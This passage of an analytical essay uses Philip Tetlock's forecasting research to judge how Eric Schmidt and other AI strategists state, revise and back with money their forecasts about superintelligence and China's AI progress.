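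This defence works only for someone near the threshold. An adviser whose confidence that superintelligence is near falls from 80% to 70% should keep recommending the frontier. Anyone who defends Schmidt this way must therefore suppose he was never very sure of it, although he told Congress in April that America had to get there first. An adviser near the threshold should also find the choice difficult and would probably split the budget, which is roughly what Schmidt recommended in December, when he wanted to compete on all fronts.

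The arithmetic can justify changing a recommendation, but not omitting the probability behind it. Schmidt and Xu gave no probability in August, so readers could not tell whether they had revised theirs slightly or substantially. They also called Silicon Valley "solely fixated" on AGI, and the headline called this an obsession. Schmidt had helped spread the idea in a strategy paper and before Congress, but they do not acknowledge this in the passages New Savanna reproduced. One sentence saying that he had argued in March for preparing for superintelligence, and still did, would have been enough.

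### What Tetlock learned from 28,000 predictions

The best evidence on how experts handle their own forecasts comes from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania. He recruited 284 people whose work involved political or economic forecasting, and they made about 28,000 predictions over almost 20 years. Herder, a bookseller, puts the number at 82,000, probably because it counts the probability of each possible outcome separately. Collins writes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review of Tetlock's 2005 book, that the participants typically had a doctorate and 12 years of experience.

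For each question, an expert divided ten points among three outcomes, such as a government losing strength, keeping its position or gaining strength. Tetlock scored the answers in two ways. Calibration measured whether things an expert called 10% likely happened about 10% of the time. Discrimination measured whether the expert gave high probabilities to what happened and low ones to what did not. An expert who always hedges can be well calibrated but discriminate badly.

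On average the experts did only slightly better than someone who gave all three outcomes equal odds, and slightly worse than a simple rule of predicting more of the same. But as Collins points out, they easily beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates. The questions were also hard and offered only sensible answers, so random guessing looked better than it would in ordinary life.

Style of thinking, not experience or professional qualifications, explained who forecast well. Tetlock borrowed the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's names for two kinds of thinker: hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything, and foxes, who draw on many ideas and distrust grand theories. In the essay that opens Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner report that hedgehogs did worse than random guessing and foxes did slightly better. Hedgehogs were also far more likely to call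 an outcome certain or impossible.

Foxes and hedgehogs also differed in how far they changed their minds. Before an event, experts estimated how likely it was if their own theory was right and how likely it was if a rival theory was right. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, then gives how far their confidence should move afterwards. For example, an expert might be 70% sure of a theory and give an event a 20% chance if the theory is right and a 60% chance if it is wrong. If the event happens, the expert's confidence should fall to about 44%. Foxes moved about 59% of the prescribed distance on average and hedgehogs 19%, according to Collins. In this example, a typical fox would end up at about 55% and a typical hedgehog at about 65%. Some hedgehogs even became more confident in their theory when the evidence went against it.

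Experts whose forecasts failed had plenty of excuses. *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs* (Tetlock, 2007), a talk given while the Iraq War was going badly, includes examples such as "It almost went my way" and the claim that an error was the right mistake to make. On WNYC Studios' radio programme *The Guessing Game*, Tetlock described another excuse, that the predicted event has not happened yet but soon will. Collins notes that almost none of the experts wanted to excuse a rival's near miss. *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses* (Tetlock, 1998) also found that experts tended to reject the idea that history had nearly gone differently when that idea threatened their preferred explanation of the past.

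The excuse about timing matters most for AI, because a forecaster who says superintelligence is a few years away can repeat the forecast every year, and a forecast that diffusion will take decades cannot be proved wrong for decades.

Foxes are especially prone to overestimating the likelihood of detailed scenarios, which affects the advice in Sullivan and Feldman's essay on eight possible worlds. When Tetlock asked experts whether Canada would break up, their probabilities added up to 100%. When he split the question into many detailed scenarios about elections, referendums and recessions, each seemed plausible, and the total rose to 158% on average and 209% among foxes. After they adjusted the numbers to add up to 100% again, the foxes' forecasts were no better than the hedgehogs'. An official who works through eight worlds could easily give too much weight to the most vivid one, presumably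 the one with the Manhattan Project.

### Revising often is not a fault in itself

Later research is more encouraging for writers who change their minds. Tetlock's team won a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence agency ran from 2011 to 2015. In *Small steps to accuracy* (2020), Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues analysed more than 400,000 of the team's predictions on almost 500 questions. The most accurate forecasters revised often and by small amounts. Weak forecasters tended to repeat their first answer or to make rare, large revisions. Those who made small revisions were more accurate mainly because their first estimates were better, so they had less to correct.

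By this standard, Schmidt's estimates for superintelligence look fairly good, because they barely changed between July and autumn 2025. His estimates of China's lag look worse, because they fell from years to almost nothing, then rose partway back and settled at six months. Some of that movement reflects real changes in Chinese models, but much of it suggests he reacted too strongly to the latest release.

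The comparison has a serious limit. Atanasov and colleagues treated forecasts as a fair guide to beliefs because the tournament rewarded honesty. On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster who gave the correct answer a probability of f received a penalty of

2(1 − f)²

A forecaster who believes an event is 30% likely gets the lowest expected penalty by answering 30%. A newspaper essayist faces no such penalty and may get more readers by sounding certain. The tournament also measured changes in probabilities, while the biggest change in Schmidt's writing was in emphasis.

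Schmidt draws on deterrence theory, economics, programming and history, but he often presents one idea at a time, as confidently as someone who relies on a single theory. Someone who reads only one of his texts may therefore miss the range of his thinking.

### Dated forecasts, probabilities, corrections and commitments

Gardner and Tetlock suggested that advocates should say in advance what outcomes they expect and when they would say "I was wrong". We can check the public record for such statements, and also look at what the strategists did with their money and careers as evidence of whether they were willing to act on their beliefs.

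| | Dated forecasts | Stated probabilities | Open corrections | Money or career |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt | Superintelligence by about 2035; self-improvement by the end of 2029 | None in his main texts | On machine learning and on China, but not on his August essay | AI investments, safety grants, a rocket company |
| Wang | No precise date; the coming year matters greatly | None in his main texts | None on MAIM | Left Scale AI to lead Meta's superintelligence division |
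| Amodei | Powerful AI as early as 2026, later 2027; a forecast about code | 25% that AI goes very badly | Narrowed the forecast about code | Left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Transformation takes decades | None, partly on principle | Now take automated AI research seriously | A book, a newsletter and their academic reputations |

In 2017 Schmidt publicly admitted that he had been wrong about machine learning, and in 2024 he did the same about China, a better record of correction than his critics might expect. But the facts were already obvious in both cases, and neither admission meant giving up a recommendation.

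Schmidt does worst on giving probabilities, and he has little reason to improve. In *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011), a reply to critics in Cato Unbound, Gardner and Tetlock explain that famous commentators avoid having their forecasts scored because a bad result would damage their reputation and even a good one would probably fall short of what their admirers expect. They write that pundits' predictions are typically "vague and cushioned from disconfirmation by complex conditionals". Schmidt says the coming years will be decisive if the San Francisco consensus is right. This is a conditional of that kind, and nobody can mark it wrong if superintelligence fails to arrive.

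Wang has the weakest record of forecasts and made the most visible career change. But a career move is strong evidence of belief only if the person stood to lose by being wrong. Meta bought nearly half of Wang's company when it hired him, so he would have done very well even if superintelligence never came. His public warning in November 2026 may have hurt him more, because it criticised an attitude common among his colleagues and competitors.

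Amodei took a bigger risk than Wang when he left OpenAI to help found Anthropic in 2021, well before ChatGPT made such companies easy to finance. The 25% he stated in September 2025 was the chance that things go "really, really badly", not a prediction of when powerful AI will arrive. "As early as 2026" gives only an earliest date, so powerful AI could arrive in 2035 without contradicting it.

To his credit, Amodei made a forecast that people could check. In March 2025 he told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. By September this was not true of the software industry as a whole. In October he said it was true inside Anthropic and at some companies that worked with it. He may well have been right about Anthropic, and AI did come to write most of the code at the leading laboratories. But he had not limited his March forecast to particular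 companies, and narrowing it afterwards resembles the defences that Tetlock recorded.

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in July 2024 that estimates of the risk of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, which is their reason for not giving probabilities. Their objection to false precision is reasonable, but without probabilities readers can't tell how confident the two are in their own view. They partly made up for this in 2025 by saying that self-improving AI would count against their thesis, and a year later they took that possibility more seriously. Of the writers in the table, they came closest to announcing a test in advance and then responding to it.

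The *AI 2027* team set a higher standard than any of them by publishing its members' median years and later revising them in public.

### What Schmidt paid for in the same months

Schmidt's grants changed much less than his essays. On 11 February 2025, three weeks before the superintelligence paper came out, his foundation announced $10 million for 27 projects on testing AI systems and making them safer. According to Schmidt Sciences' *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025), Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety would supply computing power. The recipients included Arvind Narayanan, one of the leading critics of the superintelligence framing that the paper set out. People on both sides want safety research, so the funding does not imply that Schmidt shared Narayanan's view.

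On 30 July, 20 days before the New York Times essay, the foundation joined a coalition led by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body. The members planned to spend up to $20 million on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act according to human values. Mark Greaves, director for AI at Schmidt Sciences, called alignment "the great scientific challenge of our time" in the announcement (Schmidt Sciences, 2025). UK AISI reported that the coalition later raised £27 million and chose its first 60 projects.

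In 2026 Schmidt Sciences asked for proposals on trustworthy AI, offering grants that could reach $5 million or more. One of the call's three aims was to oversee AI with superhuman capabilities where people cannot directly check whether its work is correct or safe. The foundation would be unlikely to fund this if it had come to regard superhuman AI as a distraction.

The foundation also gave smaller sums to work on adoption. In January 2026 Schmidt Sciences (2026) announced just over $3 million for 19 studies of AI in workplaces, chosen from more than 300 applications. One would test AI tools in East African banks, and another would follow their introduction at more than 1.2 million businesses in Southeast Asia. The studies are closely related to what Schmidt and Xu had recommended, but most of the money would go toward measuring how AI affects workers, not bringing AI to them.

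These grants are weak evidence that Schmidt thought superintelligence was highly probable. Ten million dollars is about 0.03% of his fortune, comparable to $100 for someone with $400,000. Research on controlling a dangerous technology is also inexpensive enough to be worth funding even if the technology has only a 5% chance of arriving. And the foundation's staff choose many of the projects months in advance, so a sudden change in Schmidt's beliefs would take time to affect the budget. The grants do suggest that he still took superintelligence seriously in August, because the foundation made new commitments just before and after the essay.

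Schmidt's investments involve more money. He was among Anthropic's first investors in May 2021, two months after his commission published its final report. The commission's draft had put AGI decades away, so he was already willing to invest in a frontier laboratory when his official forecast gave little reason for urgency. In 2025 his family office made 15 direct investments, most of them in AI, according to Family Office Hub's *Eric Schmidt family office invests in Goodfire*. Venture investors expect most of their investments to fail, so he could hold even a large portfolio like this while thinking superintelligence fairly unlikely.

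Schmidt also committed his time, becoming chief executive of the rocket maker Relativity Space after taking a controlling stake in it, as TechSpot reported. After he testified about electricity in April 2025, the journalist Eric Berger guessed on X that he had bought the company to put data centres in orbit, and Schmidt replied "Yes", according to Space Insider's *Eric Schmidt’s Quiet Play May be Launching AI Infrastructure Into Space*. Running a rocket company partly for this purpose makes sense only if demand for computing will outgrow what power stations on the ground can supply. Like his data-centre company, it is a bet on enormous use of AI and could pay off under either framing.

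Eric Schmidt's website describes the aim of one body he supports, apparently his policy think tank SCSP, as winning a technological and economic competition by 2030, which it calls "the critical window". The date suggests urgency, but it would suit a race to superintelligence or a national programme of AI adoption equally well.

### Whether steady writers were just slow

A writer may seem to do well on these tests just by ignoring the evidence and keeping the same views. AI has often moved faster than forecasters expected. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a mid-2021 contest in which experienced forecasters predicted how well the best model would do on MATH, a set of competition problems. They expected it to solve 12.7% by June 2022, and many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, but a Google model solved about 50%. AI specialists had underestimated progress even more.

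Anyone whose timeline stayed the same through those years was probably holding to one big idea despite new evidence. Schmidt's change between 2017 and 2024 was in the right direction and should count in his favour, even if it makes him look less consistent than Amodei.

Amodei's steadiness is easier to defend, because he expected rapid progress and largely got it. But Tetlock also found that hedgehogs made some of the most impressive forecasts of unlikely events, along with a great many false alarms. One success is not enough to tell whether a forecaster has a good model of AI or would have predicted rapid progress whatever the evidence. Amodei's earliest date slipped by a year, but this is weak evidence against him. Someone who expects a sudden event by a certain date should usually lower their estimate of its probability gradually while nothing happens, and raise it sharply if a breakthrough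 comes.

Narayanan and Kapoor could reply, consistently with their earlier writing, that benchmark scores are no evidence against them, and the flat profit figures of 2026 support them. That defence would be poor if AI began to run whole businesses with little human help and they still asked for more time, but AI has not yet done so.

Asking the same people the same question repeatedly is one way to tell a steady forecaster from a stubborn one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a panel of experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute questions this way, and leaves open whether the field's shorter timelines reflect real learning or an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years away. If Schmidt had given probabilities as a member of such a panel in March and August 2025, they would be better evidence about his change of emphasis than the two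 texts are.
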